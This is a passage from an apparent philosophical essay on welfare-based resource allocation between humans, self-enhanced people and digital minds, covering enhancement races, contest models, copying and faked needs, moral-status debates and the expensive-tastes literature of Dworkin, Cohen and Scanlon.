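With a larger improvement, the race could leave everyone worse off. Suppose two people, each with an efficiency of 1, share 100 units of resources, so each has a welfare of 50. Each can undergo a treatment that doubles her efficiency but also takes away 60 units of welfare, perhaps because it weakens attachments she values. Under the rule, the shares don't depend on this loss. The table shows one person's welfare after subtracting it.

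| | The other person stays the same | The other person doubles her efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| She stays the same | 50 | 33 |
| She doubles her efficiency | 73 | 40 |

She does better with the treatment whatever the other person does. The other person can reason the same way, so both take it and end up with 40, although they would have had 50 if neither had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the treatment cost less than 50 units, both would be better off than if neither had taken it.

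The incentive also depends on how fast returns diminish. If a claimant who uses resources *x* with efficiency *k* has welfare (*k*·*x*)^(1−η)/(1−η), a higher η means faster diminishing returns. When the rule maximizes total welfare, moving a tiny amount of resources between claimants leaves total welfare unchanged. The social benefit of a small improvement in *k* therefore comes only from the improver's better use of her existing share. Her own incentive also includes the welfare she gains or loses as her share changes. With *n* equal claimants, that incentive is 1 + (1 − 1/*n*)(1 − η)/η times the social benefit.

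| η | Two claimants | Very many claimants |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 2.5 | 4 |
| ½ | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| rising without limit | approaches 0.5 | approaches 0 |

Above η = 1, a claimant loses part of her share when she improves, so she has too little reason to improve. Kaplow's argument does not apply here, because the less efficient claimant now gains more from an extra unit. The bottom row approaches a rule that makes everyone equally well off. Kaplow says that under such a rule people would be indifferent between expensive and inexpensive tastes. In the model, this is true only with many claimants. With two, the improver keeps half of what her improvement adds.

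### Contests in which effort produces nothing

Economists often study wasteful competition with a model that Gordon Tullock published in 1980. Contestants spend money to win a prize, and each one's chance of winning equals her share of the total spending. The spending has no other effect. In equilibrium, *n* equal contestants together spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize's value.

A race in real efficiency produces something, but it isn't always much less wasteful than one that produces nothing. In the earlier model, welfare is *k*·*x* and shares are proportional to efficiency. If reaching an efficiency of *k* uses up an amount of welfare proportional to *k*², then in equilibrium the *n* claimants keep a fraction (2*n* − 1)/*n*² of the net welfare they could have had by agreeing on the best level of enhancement. They keep far more if the amount used up is proportional to *k*³, because it rises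 steeply enough to stop them from going far beyond that level.

| Claimants | Kept if cost rises with *k*² | Kept if cost rises with *k*³ | Prize kept in Tullock's contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 92% | 50% |
| 10 | 19% | 76% | 10% |
| 100 | 2% | 71% | 1% |

Contests become more wasteful when small differences in spending decide the winner. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a formula for a general version of Tullock's contest, in which the chance of winning is proportional to spending raised to a power τ. With τ = 1, each of *n* rivals can expect to gain 1/*n*² of the prize's value after subtracting what they spend. With τ = 1.5, two rivals can expect to gain an eighth each, and three can expect to gain nothing. Once τ reaches 2, even two rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth.

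When returns do not diminish, a welfare-maximizing rule gives everything to the most efficient claimant, which creates the most extreme contest. *Search Contests* (2026) models a similar race. Players pay for one random draw after another, each stops when satisfied with a result, and the best result wins. The players could be people trying successive modifications of their minds. If ten players compete for a prize worth 1,000 and each draw costs 1, each makes 100 draws on average. Together they spend an average of 1,000, so each can expect to gain nothing.

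In a real race for efficiency, the winner would be able to live better on the resources. This makes winning more valuable, so equal rivals would spend more to win and could still gain nothing on average. The losers' enhancement would be wasted because they would have no resources left to use it on.

The waste might be limited because the real competition would happen in stages and between unequal rivals. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) examines contests in which rivals fight a series of battles, such as a best-of-five match. It finds that the rivals' combined spending never reaches the full value of the prize, partly because of a "discouragement effect" in which players who fall behind try less hard. But the upper limit on waste approaches the full value of the prize as the minimum number of battles grows, and a race to improve minds would have no obvious last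 battle. Inequality might limit waste because a human far behind the digital minds has little reason to compete for a prize that only the leader gets. The most wasteful competition would therefore probably be among the digital minds and their developers.

### Copying and faking

A claimant can win resources without becoming more efficient. Suppose two claimants with an efficiency of 1 share 100 units in proportion to efficiency. One of them either becomes ten times as efficient, makes nine copies of herself, or convinces the allocator that she is ten times as efficient when she isn't. In all three cases, she and any copies together receive about 91 units. This calculation leaves out the resources each strategy requires.

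| Strategy | Welfare of the claimant and any copies | Welfare of the other claimant | Total | Total if the other does the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Real efficiency | 909 | 9 | 918 | 1,000 |
| Copying | 91 | 9 | 100 | 100 |
| Faking | 91 | 9 | 100 | 100 |

Copying makes the original claimant worse off, since she and her nine copies receive only 9 units each. She still has reason to do it if she cares about her copies as much as herself, or if she controls their income. If the other claimant also makes nine copies, each group again gets half of the resources, and each individual gets a tenth of what each original had. Total welfare would rise if resources had diminishing returns, and someone who values happy new lives could welcome that, but the original claimants would still be poorer.

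Shulman and Bostrom warn that population growth among digital minds could make claims to transfer payments "effectively insatiable". In the basic-income example, an equal payment would no longer keep a human alive once the population passed 166. They expect that if people could duplicate themselves, societies would change their constitutions to stop whoever could afford the most "voting-clones" from winning elections. Otherwise the winner could rewrite the allocation rule.

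An allocator can count copies, but faked feelings are much harder to detect, because a claimant who exaggerates all her feelings equally can keep making the same choices. Her choices might show that she would give up two hours of music for one hour of conversation, but not how much either is worth compared with someone else's pleasures.

Giving everyone's preferences equal weight would remove the reward for exaggerating them, but also the reward for having stronger ones. An allocator who wants to respond to real differences needs evidence beyond a mind's own claims, such as signs of emotion. Shulman and Bostrom mention dispositions to smile, feel stressed or concentrate as possible signs that a preference matters to well-being, and think a digital mind could probably have them. But an engineer might also build a mind that showed these signs without having the feelings. A designer could even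 give it a sincere but mistaken belief about how intense its pleasures are, so that it could mislead the allocator without lying.

### The cost of proving efficiency

An allocator who distrusted such reports might ask claimants to prove their efficiency by doing something that inefficient beings find harder. Economists call this signalling, as when a worker gets a degree partly to show employers how able she is. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, calculate the fraction of the benefit that signalling uses up. If the benefit of being judged to have a certain ability is proportional to that ability raised to the power β, and the cost of a given signal is proportional to the person's real ability raised to the power −σ, the wasted fraction is β/(β + σ).

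The fraction of the reward that people spend competing for it doesn't depend on how hard the test is or how large the reward is. When the test gets harder, people do less of it and spend the same in total. When the reward gets larger, they spend proportionately more. In one winner-take-all version with *N* competitors, the fraction is (*N* − 1)/*N*, the same as in Tullock's contest.

Frankel and Kartik do not discuss claims based on welfare, but their formula fits the simple model of proportional shares when there are many claimants. A claimant's resources are then proportional to the efficiency the allocator believes she has, and her welfare is those resources multiplied by her real efficiency. If achieving a given test result takes the same amount of welfare from every claimant, β and σ are both 1, and honest claimants lose half of the welfare they get from their resources to proving that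 they deserve those resources.

A test that required claimants to spend resources rather than effort would not show who turns resources into welfare more efficiently. A more efficient claimant gains more welfare from a larger share, but she also loses more from each unit she spends on the test, and these two effects cancel. If the test is worthwhile for her, it is just as worthwhile for an inefficient claimant who wants to pass as efficient.

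### Engineered need

A welfare-maximizing rule allocates resources according to how much they would raise each claimant's welfare. Raising a being's welfare from −100 to 0 counts as much as raising it from 0 to 100, so a claimant can strengthen her claim by ensuring that she would be worse off without the resources.

Suppose one unit of resources would raise a human's welfare by 60 and a digital mind's by 20, from 0 to 20. A rule that gives the unit to whoever gains more from it would give it to the human. The digital mind is then redesigned so that it suffers without the unit, at −100, but still reaches 20 with it. The unit now makes a difference of 120 to the digital mind, so the rule gives it the unit. The digital mind is 20 better off than before, the human is 60 worse off, and total welfare has fallen from 60 to 20. A prioritarian rule would be even easier to exploit, because it gives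 extra weight to gains for the badly off.

The strategy is risky for the being that uses it. If the probability of not receiving the unit is *q*, the digital mind can expect 20 − 120*q*, which is positive only when *q* is below one-sixth. The risk grows when others use the same strategy, because if two minds depend on the same unit in this way, one of them ends up at −100. A claimant who loses a race in real efficiency may also get nothing, but becoming more efficient has not made going without worse for her. An owner who profits from the resources his digital minds receive might still build them this way, since he would not share their suffering.

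Some people hold that preventing terrible lives matters more than creating good ones. Shulman and Bostrom note that on this view, humans should make large sacrifices to prevent the creation of digital minds with enormous negative welfare. Anyone who could credibly threaten to create such minds could therefore demand a great deal from people who hold this view. Shulman and Bostrom's proposed compromise includes measures against the "ultra-efficient production of disvalue", but they do not discuss beings whose designers make them needy in order to obtain resources.

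New needs can also arise without any such plan. Shulman and Bostrom think developers may frequently replace obsolete digital minds with newer editions. Many minds that are psychologically mature and able to live for a long time would then die very young unless somebody paid to keep them running. If early death is a great deprivation, each of them would have an especially strong claim to support. In a related point about insurance, Kaplow argues that people may take less care to avoid developing an expensive taste by accident if they know they will be compensated for it. An upload with similar protection might be careless about modifications that would make her miserable on slower hardware.

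### People who cannot or will not enhance

Some people will not be able to afford enhancement, and others will refuse it because they value their present lives. Suppose 100 equally efficient people share resources equally, and 99 of them become a hundred times as efficient. Under the square-root rule, the remaining person's share falls from 1% to about 0.01%. With η = 2 in the diminishing-returns formula above, it rises to about 9%, because the others need much less to live well. The unenhanced therefore have reason to fear a race under some rules but not others.

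Unenhanced people might also lose moral protection. Agar's *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (2012) considers "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than ordinary people ("mere persons"). A change that only made someone happier would not obviously make her a post-person, but enhancing her mind to get more from life might do so as a side effect.

Allen Buchanan doubts that there is such a line. On the view he favours, a person is a being who can reason about what to do and hold others to account, and everyone with this ability has the same status. People differ greatly in how well they reason, and hardly anyone thinks that better reasoners count for more. Buchanan concludes that cognitive enhancement would probably leave a person's moral status unchanged.

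Agar replies that the equality of existing people is compatible with a further threshold far above them. A language school might put students with different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class and still have an advanced class. He also explains why nobody can say what the higher threshold would be. If it consisted of a cognitive ability, anyone who properly understood that ability would already have it. Humans would have to defer to cognitively superior beings, as a moderately good mathematics student defers to a better one.

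Agar argues that such beings would probably recognize a higher status, extrapolating from three levels that many philosophers accept: rocks, sentient animals and persons. This is a weak basis for the conclusion because only the step from sentient animals to persons depends on reasoning, while the step from rocks to animals depends on the ability to feel. Enhanced beings would also have a stake in judging their own status to be higher, so their judgment could be biased even if it were sincere.

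Another obstacle is that persons already seem to have the strongest possible protection, because it is wrong to sacrifice one for the benefit of others. Agar reports Jeff McMahan's reply that this protection comes in degrees. Most people would accept sacrificing a few nuclear plant workers to stop a reactor from destroying a town. A being might have higher status if it would be wrong to sacrifice it even to save that many ordinary people.

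However, existing moral beliefs do not consistently tie protection to mental ability. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) observes that most people would allow doctors to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human adult. Nobody suggests doing the same to a human with equally limited mental abilities, and most people think society should spend a lot to keep such a person alive. Unenhanced humans could hope for similar protection in a society of enhanced ones. But McMahan thinks nobody has satisfactorily justified treating the chimpanzee and the human differently, so this hope depends on a belief that may be unjustified.

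### Whether the harm to them would be justified

Agar's case against creating post-persons assumes that post-persons would treat mere persons only in ways morality allows. Humans use monkeys in lethal experiments to find treatments for human diseases, and many consider this permissible because monkeys have a lower status. Agar argues that post-persons might likewise be entitled to use humans. At present it is wrong to sacrifice a person merely to produce great benefits for others, but he thinks this may be because no being has a higher status than a person. If so, creating post-persons would remove this protection from people who had not themselves changed.

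Agar doubts that humans would receive enough in return. Monkeys used in research on Parkinson's disease do not get the resulting therapy ahead of any human patient. Similarly, post-persons might give benefits to mere persons only after meeting all of their own needs. He calls post-persons "morally needy beings" and concludes that people should avoid creating those needs, since nobody is obliged to create post-persons. Once post-persons exist, mere persons can complain only about the decision to create them, not about how post-persons treat mere persons.

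*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* gives an example closer to the dispute over resources. Adults have political institutions that exclude young children and that some cognitively disabled adults cannot understand. Beings capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might be entitled to introduce institutions that ordinary humans could not use. Humans would then have little influence over the rules that set their share of resources.

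Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, accepts that higher moral status is possible but rejects Agar's conclusion. He points out that Agar predicts how perfectly just post-persons would behave from how humans treat animals, which is often unjust. If morality required humans to compensate animals fully, and humans always did so, animals might be no worse off for humans' existence. Douglas also argues that uncompensated harm would not settle the matter. He imagines a godlike observer who can add persons to a world of animals. The animals would be worse off, but the persons would often have rich lives, and it is far from obvious that creating them would be wrong.

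Douglas thinks the case is stronger when existing people become post-persons themselves. If they survive the change, they benefit from it, partly because others may no longer sacrifice them so easily. In *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (2013), he argues that the distribution of this protection need not become worse overall, even if unenhanced humans lose some of theirs. *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?* (2013) likewise objects that Agar's argument favours mere persons. These replies are persuasive from an impartial observer's position, but they do little to reassure someone who cannot afford enhancement. They also add to the pressure to race, because anyone who expects others to become post-persons has a reason to become one too.

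Sparrow (2012), in *The Perils of Post-Persons*, thinks both sides are too trusting. He considers it more important to know how post-persons would actually behave, and human treatment of animals suggests that post-persons might not respect the rights of their inferiors. He also argues that interest-based accounts of moral status almost directly imply that beings with more interests, or more powerful ones, could have higher status than humans.

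A being can have a stronger claim to resources without having higher moral status. *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* (Douglas, 2012) describes a model that David DeGrazia tentatively defends, in which all sentient beings have equal status but some are owed more because their interests are stronger or more numerous. A welfare-based allocation rule works similarly. Even if Buchanan is right and enhancement leaves everyone's status equal, an unenhanced human could still lose most of her resources to beings who gain more from them.

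### Why there might be no race

No government allocates resources by measuring how much welfare each recipient would gain. Shulman and Bostrom observe that states generally give more to their own citizens than to foreigners, even when the foreigners are poorer and would benefit more. Where custom, citizenship or property decides who gets what, people don't get a larger share by becoming more efficient at turning resources into welfare. A race would begin only if an institution adopted a welfare-based rule, or if people expected one to do so and prepared for it.

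People also have good reasons to enhance themselves without such a rule. Kaplow notes that inexpensive tastes give more satisfaction from the same resources, so he calls the choice of an expensive taste "prima facie irrational". In the model of proportional shares, at least half of a claimant's incentive would remain if her share were fixed. The rule could therefore speed up enhancement that would happen anyway, and observers might find it hard to tell how much competition had contributed.

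Existing preferences could slow the race. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves, for a formal model of a rational agent, that an agent will not choose to change its utility function if it judges possible changes by its present one. For example, a woman who wants above all to finish a cathedral might see that she could become perfectly content watching clouds, but she would reject that change because it would leave the cathedral unfinished. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) separates changes to an agent's goals from changes to its policy, meaning the way it chooses its actions. Becoming a cloud-watcher would require a change of goals, but the woman could become a better planner and still want to finish the cathedral.

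The result applies less to changes that people already want. Someone who hopes to be happier can accept a treatment for low mood without adopting a new goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* also quotes the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's conclusion that a self-improving program could rewrite its goals if it first proved that the change was useful according to its present goals. A welfare-based rule could make such a change useful. If the allocator gave building materials to whoever would enjoy a cathedral most, the woman could get more of them by coming to enjoy cathedrals more intensely.

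This reluctance would restrain people who change themselves more than it would restrain developers who create new minds. A mind that does not exist yet has no preferences to protect, so its developer can give it whatever desires would earn the largest share.

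## Whether deliberately cultivated capacity deserves less: the expensive-tastes debate

If people can get a larger share of resources by changing themselves, a society has to decide whether deliberate changes should count. Political philosophers have argued since the 1970s about nearly the opposite case, in which someone deliberately becomes harder to satisfy and then asks for more. They had ordinary human tastes in mind, so applying their arguments to self-enhancement or digital minds goes beyond what they claimed.

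### Louis and Jude

The debate starts from equality of welfare, the view that a just society makes everyone equally well off. G. A. Cohen's *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989) discusses John Rawls's example of two people, one content with milk, bread and beans, the other distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Equality of welfare would give the wine drinker a higher income. Rawls objected that people help to form their own preferences, so others may let them bear the consequences of their "lack of foresight or self-discipline".

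Ronald Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, made the objection more precise with the example of Louis, who schools himself to want ancient claret and plovers' eggs because he thinks the new taste will make his life better in some way. He then needs these luxuries to reach an ordinary level of welfare. Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, quotes Dworkin's remark that acting so deliberately makes Louis's claim, if anything, less appealing than that of someone who tries an expensive pleasure on a whim and gets hooked.

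Suppose Louis and a neighbour share 100 units of resources equally and each unit gives its owner one unit of welfare, so both have a welfare of 50. Louis then acquires a taste that halves the welfare he gets from each unit. To equalise their welfare again, the state has to give him 67 units and leave her 33, which gives each a welfare of 33. The neighbour has lost a third of her resources without changing anything about herself. Louis is also worse off by this measure, so he must value his new taste for something the measure leaves out.

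Dworkin also describes Jude, who had very modest desires until he read Hemingway and cultivated a love of bullfights. He now needs more money than before to reach an average level of welfare, but still less than anyone else does. For example, he might have needed 20 units before and need 35 now, while an average person needs 50. Like Louis, he deliberately made himself more expensive to satisfy, yet it seems harsh to refuse him the fare to Spain when he would still have less than everybody else.

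### Dworkin's answer: fair shares

Dworkin concluded that equality of welfare is the wrong aim. In his view, Louis should not get more, because he would then have more than his fair share. He thought a theory of justice has to define fair shares independently of how much welfare people get from them.

Dworkin argues for this with another pair, Jack and Jill, who have the same resources, are equally healthy and enjoy their days about equally. Jack thinks any busy life is full of value, while Jill has higher standards and thinks her life has little value. If a state asked them to rate their lives, Jill would appear worse off, but Dworkin sees no reason to transfer resources to her. The two differ in their beliefs about what makes a life valuable, and their lives are much the same.

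Dworkin argues that what matters for justice is how much each person can reasonably regret about their life. People can reasonably regret lacking the normal powers that most people have, or the resources they are entitled to, but not lacking supernatural powers or the life they could have led with an unfairly large share of the world's resources. One must therefore know what a fair share is before deciding whose life has gone worse in this sense.

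A defender of equality of welfare might define a fair share as one that leaves everyone with the same amount of reasonable regret. Dworkin replies that this leads to an infinite regress. Working out how much of Jack's regret is reasonable requires comparing his life with the life he would have under a fair distribution. But checking whether a distribution is fair requires knowing how much Jack and the others would reasonably regret under it, which requires a comparison with yet another distribution.

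Dworkin's alternative, equality of resources, compensates people who lack material resources or have weaker physical and mental powers, but not people whose tastes are expensive. He makes an exception for cravings that people wish they did not have, which he treats as handicaps. Louis and Jude would each get the same income as everyone else.

Under equality of resources, a self-enhanced human would receive an equal share and could keep all the extra welfare she got from it. Dworkin's remark about supernatural powers suggests that her unenhanced neighbours could not reasonably regret not having the life of a super-beneficiary. But this depends on what is normal. If nearly all minds were super-beneficiaries, ordinary human abilities might count as a deficit, and equality of resources might then require compensating people who had only those abilities.

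### Choice and luck

Richard Arneson argued in 1989 that an egalitarian can reject Louis's claim and still use welfare as the measure of equality. He proposed equality of opportunity for welfare, which requires that people have equal chances of a good life. Someone who ends up with less welfare because he gambled and lost, wasted chances that others took or sacrificed his comfort to an ideal has no claim to compensation. Louis could have had an ordinary level of welfare on an ordinary income, so he has no claim either.

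Cohen agrees that Louis's choice defeats his claim, and says this also answers Dworkin's argument about regret, since shares could be fair when they give people equal opportunity for welfare. But he thinks Arneson and Dworkin both consider too few kinds of disadvantage. He imagines a man with paralysed legs who has such a happy temperament that he needs very little to enjoy life. Egalitarians would still give him a wheelchair, although he does not lack opportunity for welfare. The same man can move his arms better than most people, but they hurt badly afterwards unless he takes an expensive medicine. Egalitarians would pay for the medicine too, although his arms lack none of the physical powers Dworkin's theory covers. Cohen therefore proposes "equal access to advantage", where advantage includes both welfare and resources.

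Cohen distinguishes choice from luck, holding a person responsible for an expensive taste if he could have avoided forming it or could now unlearn it. To illustrate a taste that is a matter of luck, he describes Paul, who loves photography, and Fred, who loves fishing. Fishing is cheap and photography expensive because many more people fish. Paul hates fishing and could not have helped it. Dworkin would give him no extra money, since he can afford to fish as easily as Fred can, but Cohen would subsidize his photography.

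The three theories also have different implications for Jude. Arneson's would give him only the 20 units he needed originally, because he could have avoided developing a taste for bullfighting. Dworkin's would give him the standard 50. Cohen sees no clear injustice in giving him the 35 he now needs to watch bullfights in Spain, but thinks Jude might fairly accept somewhat less than 50 because of his "fortunate high ability to get welfare out of resources". Jude resembles a super-beneficiary more than anyone else in this debate does, but Cohen treats his ability as a reason to give him less, whereas a welfare-maximizing rule could entitle him to more than other people.

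Cohen raises a related difficulty about cheerfulness, which makes a life better but is neither a taste nor an ability. Dworkin, in conversation with him, called gloominess a borderline case and suggested asking whether a person would have insured against turning out gloomy. Cohen likes this test, but only because people insure against bad luck, which he thinks is what matters. Treatment for low mood, the most accessible way for living people to raise their welfare efficiency, likewise changes something that is neither a taste nor an ability.

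Critics may say that this makes justice depend on whether people have free will. Cohen accepts that it may, but he adds that choices can be more or less genuine, and that a state can respond in proportion to how genuine they are. For example, the more a person knew about the consequences of a choice, the less reason he has to complain about them.

### Tastes that people believe in

In a 2004 essay, *Expensive Taste Rides Again*, Cohen revised his position to make clear that a person can be denied compensation only if he is responsible for the cost of his taste, and not just for having it. In Knight's discussion of the essay, Steve and Harry have £10 each. Harry gets 10 units of welfare from each £2 hamburger, so he can reach 50. Steve gets only one unit from a hamburger and 10 from a steak, but a steak costs £10. He once had Harry's taste and trained himself out of it when steaks also cost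 £2. If he could not have foreseen the rise in price, Cohen thinks he deserves compensation. By the same reasoning, an upload who chose a more detailed emulation of her brain while electricity was cheap might have a claim if the price of electricity later rose unexpectedly.

Cohen's larger revision concerns what he calls brute and judgmental tastes. His own liking for Diet Coke is brute, because he doesn't think there is anything especially good about the drink. A love of difficult music is judgmental if it rests on a belief that the music is worth hearing. Cohen decided that a person may deserve compensation for a judgmental taste even if he chose to develop it, because it is unreasonable to expect people to turn away from what they believe is valuable.

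Knight objects that nearly every chosen taste rests on some judgment. A man who deliberately trains himself to like Diet Coke must see some point in doing so. If he tries it out of curiosity, he judges that it is worth finding out what it tastes like. Even a man who chooses his drinks by rolling dice believes in living that way. Only someone who acts on pure impulse makes no such judgment, and he seems less responsible than the others. Cohen would therefore have hardly any grounds for refusing anyone compensation, including Louis, who developed his taste for claret because he wanted a better life.

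Knight prefers to treat sincere judgment as something that may reduce a person's responsibility. How much it does so would depend on how painful it would have been for her to act against her judgment, what she knew about the cost, and which account of free will is correct. This avoids Cohen's sharp line, though Knight leaves open how much allowance to make.

### Does anyone choose a taste?

Dworkin's more general reply to Arneson and Cohen was that people choose their tastes because of desires they did not choose. Louis cultivated a taste for claret because he already wanted a certain kind of life, and he did not choose to want that. If the same is true of every chosen taste, then no one is responsible for any taste, and equality of opportunity for welfare requires compensation for them all. Dworkin therefore called that principle "equality of welfare under a different name".

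Welfare luck egalitarianism is the view that people should be equally well off except where differences reflect their choices. Dworkin claims that it either collapses into equality of welfare or relies on an account of luck that is incoherent or cannot justify redistribution. Holtug (2015) rejects both charges in *Welfare Luck Egalitarianism and Expensive Tastes*. According to Knight, Cohen answers that welfare luck egalitarianism would still differ in principle from equality of welfare even if all tastes were unchosen. This is correct, but it would be little help to a government that wanted a reason to refuse Louis.

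A better answer is that control comes in degrees. Louis did not choose his deepest desires, just as a man with chronic pain did not choose his pain, but Louis could have reconsidered his plan, and the man in pain has no comparable option. A theory can account for this difference without requiring that people choose every desire behind their decisions.

The dispute matters for self-enhancement because a person who raises her own capacity also acts on desires she did not choose. If Dworkin is right, she is no more responsible for her new efficiency than a digital mind is for the efficiency its engineers gave it.

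### Urgency instead of intensity

Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, doubts that the strength of a person's preferences should determine the strength of her claims. He argues that people usually judge a claim's urgency by an objective standard, although he admits that the reasons for this seem inconclusive and may be circular. In an example that Cohen quotes, a man would forgo a decent diet to build a monument to his god, but his claim to help with the monument is still weaker than a claim to help with getting enough to eat.

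On Scanlon's view, it makes no difference whether a person chose an interest or came to it by chance. People can take up an interest or leave it alone, which shows that a life can do without it. He suggests that expensive tastes have weak claims for this reason, which people mistake for a point about choice.

Cohen offers a counterexample in which two people have the same expensive interest, which neither can now lose. One developed it knowing exactly what it would cost, and the other acquired it without knowing this. Cohen thinks justice favours the one who didn't know. He also doubts that urgent interests have to be universal, since religion is urgent for believers and many people have no religion. Scanlon suggests that religion "or something like it" is central to everyone's life, but Cohen cannot see what the equivalent would be.

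Cohen's first example shows at most that choice can weaken a claim, not that an intense desire creates a strong one. Scanlon's point about intensity is useful to humans. A mind that would get enormous pleasure from a few more units of electricity might have a weaker claim than a person who needs them to stay warm, however the mind came to be that way. But a digital mind that needs electricity to keep existing also has an urgent claim, so Scanlon's standard does not settle the basic-income example, where humans and digital minds all need their payments to survive. It is also unclear whose lives should determine what is urgent when humans are a small minority, since something most humans can live without might be central to the life of nearly every digital mind.

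### Reversing the case

Louis becomes less efficient and asks the state to restore his welfare, whereas a self-enhanced human becomes more efficient and asks for more because each unit now benefits her more. The table compares the two cases. In each, two neighbours share 100 units and both start with an efficiency of 1 and a welfare of 50, then only one of them changes. The last rule in each group makes shares proportional to efficiency, as the square-root rule from earlier sections does.

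| Change and rule | Share of the person who changed | Neighbour's share | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louis halves his efficiency: equal welfare | 67 | 33 | 67 |
| Louis halves his efficiency: equal resources | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Louis halves his efficiency: proportional shares | 33 | 67 | 83 |
| Enhancer doubles her efficiency: equal welfare | 33 | 67 | 133 |
| Enhancer doubles her efficiency: equal resources | 50 | 50 | 150 |
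| Enhancer doubles her efficiency: proportional shares | 67 | 33 | 167 |

Louis gains resources when the rule equalizes welfare, and the enhancer gains them when the rule favours efficiency. In both cases, the neighbour ends up with 33 units because someone else changed themselves. But Louis's change reduces total welfare from 100 to 67, while the enhancer's raises it to 167.

Part of the case against Louis is that he wastes resources by getting less from them than they could provide. Cohen describes people who need twice the usual income because they buy their food at Fortnum's, an expensive London shop, when they could walk to a street market. The enhancer isn't wasteful in this way unless her enhancement used up more than it added. Rawls's complaint about poor self-discipline doesn't fit her either, since she may have worked hard to change.

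The objection about shifting costs to others does apply to someone who deliberately deepens her capacity for joy. Cohen does not criticize people for cultivating expensive tastes, because they may have all kinds of good reasons. He says only that other people are not responsible for paying for the result. Her reasons may be equally good, and her neighbour may be equally unwilling to pay.

The enhancer can correctly answer that her neighbour's 17 units now do more good with her, but most of the benefit of her enhancement does not depend on moving them. If both keep 50 units, the enhancement raises total welfare from 100 to 150, and the whole increase goes to her. Moving the 17 units raises her welfare by another 33 and lowers her neighbour's by 17, so it adds only about 17 to the total.

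She might also say that she deserves a reward for her effort. Rawls was reluctant to reward effort, because people with more natural ability find it easier to try hard and nobody can measure how much of their effort comes from this good fortune. Cohen finds this hard to reconcile with Rawls's treatment of tastes. If people are only partly responsible for both, it seems odd to make them bear the full cost of an expensive taste but give them nothing for their effort. The enhancer could conclude that if Louis must live with the bad results of cultivating himself, she should enjoy the good results. But she already enjoys them on a fixed share, where her welfare doubles, so treating her consistently with Louis does not require giving her any of her neighbour's share.

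Dworkin's objection that Louis asks for more than his fair share also applies to her, if fair shares do not depend on welfare. Utilitarians think they do, because they define a fair share as whatever produces the most good. On their view, how someone acquired a capacity matters only because of the incentives that Kaplow described.

Sen's objection to giving the pleasure-wizard more income also applies to the enhancer, but not to Louis, who is worse off than his neighbour. Under equality of welfare, the enhancer's share falls to 33 units, and both people end up with welfare of 67. This is Cohen's deduction for Jude taken to its limit. An egalitarian would therefore refuse to give the enhancer more whether she cultivated her high efficiency or was born with it.

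### Who did the cultivating

Whether someone deliberately cultivated a capacity matters most to people who want to send resources where they do more good but don't want claimants to benefit from engineering themselves. They might adopt a rule that gives more to claimants who use resources more efficiently, but ignores any efficiency the claimants chose to acquire.

Such a rule would treat humans and digital minds very differently. Knight notes that a taste does not count as chosen if a person's upbringing or a hypnotist gave it to him. A digital mind's original capacities seem even less chosen, because the mind did not exist when engineers designed it. Suppose a human raises her efficiency from 1 to 1,000 and shares resources with a digital mind built with an efficiency of 1,000. Dividing the resources in proportion to efficiency gives them half each if the rule counts her new efficiency,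 but gives her 0.1% if the rule ignores it.

The same would happen between two humans. Suppose two sisters have identical abilities and an efficiency of 1,000, but one was enhanced as an embryo at her parents' request and the other chose an equally effective treatment at 30. The rule would give the first sister 1,000 times as much as the second. Anyone who understood the rule would want to be enhanced by someone else, early enough that nobody could say she had agreed to it.

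Uploading would make this easier to arrange. A woman could hire a company to scan her brain and enhance the copy before switching it on. If the copy is the same person as the woman, it chose its capacities, so they don't count under the rule. They count in full if the copy is a new person, because it then chose nothing. If survival is a matter of degree, the copy's claim would be stronger the less of the woman survived in it.

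However, the rule penalizes the human only because it combines a test of responsibility with a reward for efficiency. Cohen's own theory would favour her over the digital mind. He wants people to have equal advantages except where an inequality reflects their choices. Jude's ability to live well on little is good luck, which is why he may have to accept a smaller income. A digital mind's built-in efficiency is also good luck, so the same deduction should apply to it. A human who had the same opportunities as everyone else and worked to improve herself could keep both her ordinary share and the extra welfare she got from it. But if other people had no access to enhancement, her advantage would partly reflect luck too.

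Someone who wants to keep the rule could hold digital minds responsible for what they can change now. Cohen holds a person responsible for a taste he could unlearn, and a digital mind may be able to edit itself more easily than a human can. Cohen also says that someone who could overcome a disadvantage may ask for help overcoming it, but not for compensation instead, unless compensation would cost less. This is a sensible way to treat a mind whose makers designed it to suffer without extra resources. The state could offer to remove the vulnerability, and a mind that refused would have a weaker claim to the resources.

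The test works less well for a mind that gets a great deal out of life. To escape responsibility for its efficiency, it would have to make itself less happy, which would be a strange thing to ask of it. A determined developer could also exploit Cohen's later view by building a mind that loved an expensive pursuit, sincerely judged it worthwhile and regretted only that it cost so much. Such a mind would meet Cohen's conditions for compensation, even though its developer had designed the judgment that excused its expensive taste.

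Another reply is that the developer should pay for whatever extra claim the mind's capacities create, because he chose them, just as parents pay for the children they decide to have. As long as the developer can pay, this removes the advantage of having someone else do the engineering. If he goes bankrupt, either the mind loses its support because of a decision it did not make, or its neighbours bear the cost.

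Another view is that origins are irrelevant. Scanlon holds this for preferences, and Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky hold that a being's moral status does not depend on how it came into existence. The two sisters would then have equal claims, as would the enhanced human and the digital mind. But if the rule rewarded efficiency, nothing would protect their neighbours from losing resources to beings engineered to use them more efficiently.

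### Enhancing only to keep up

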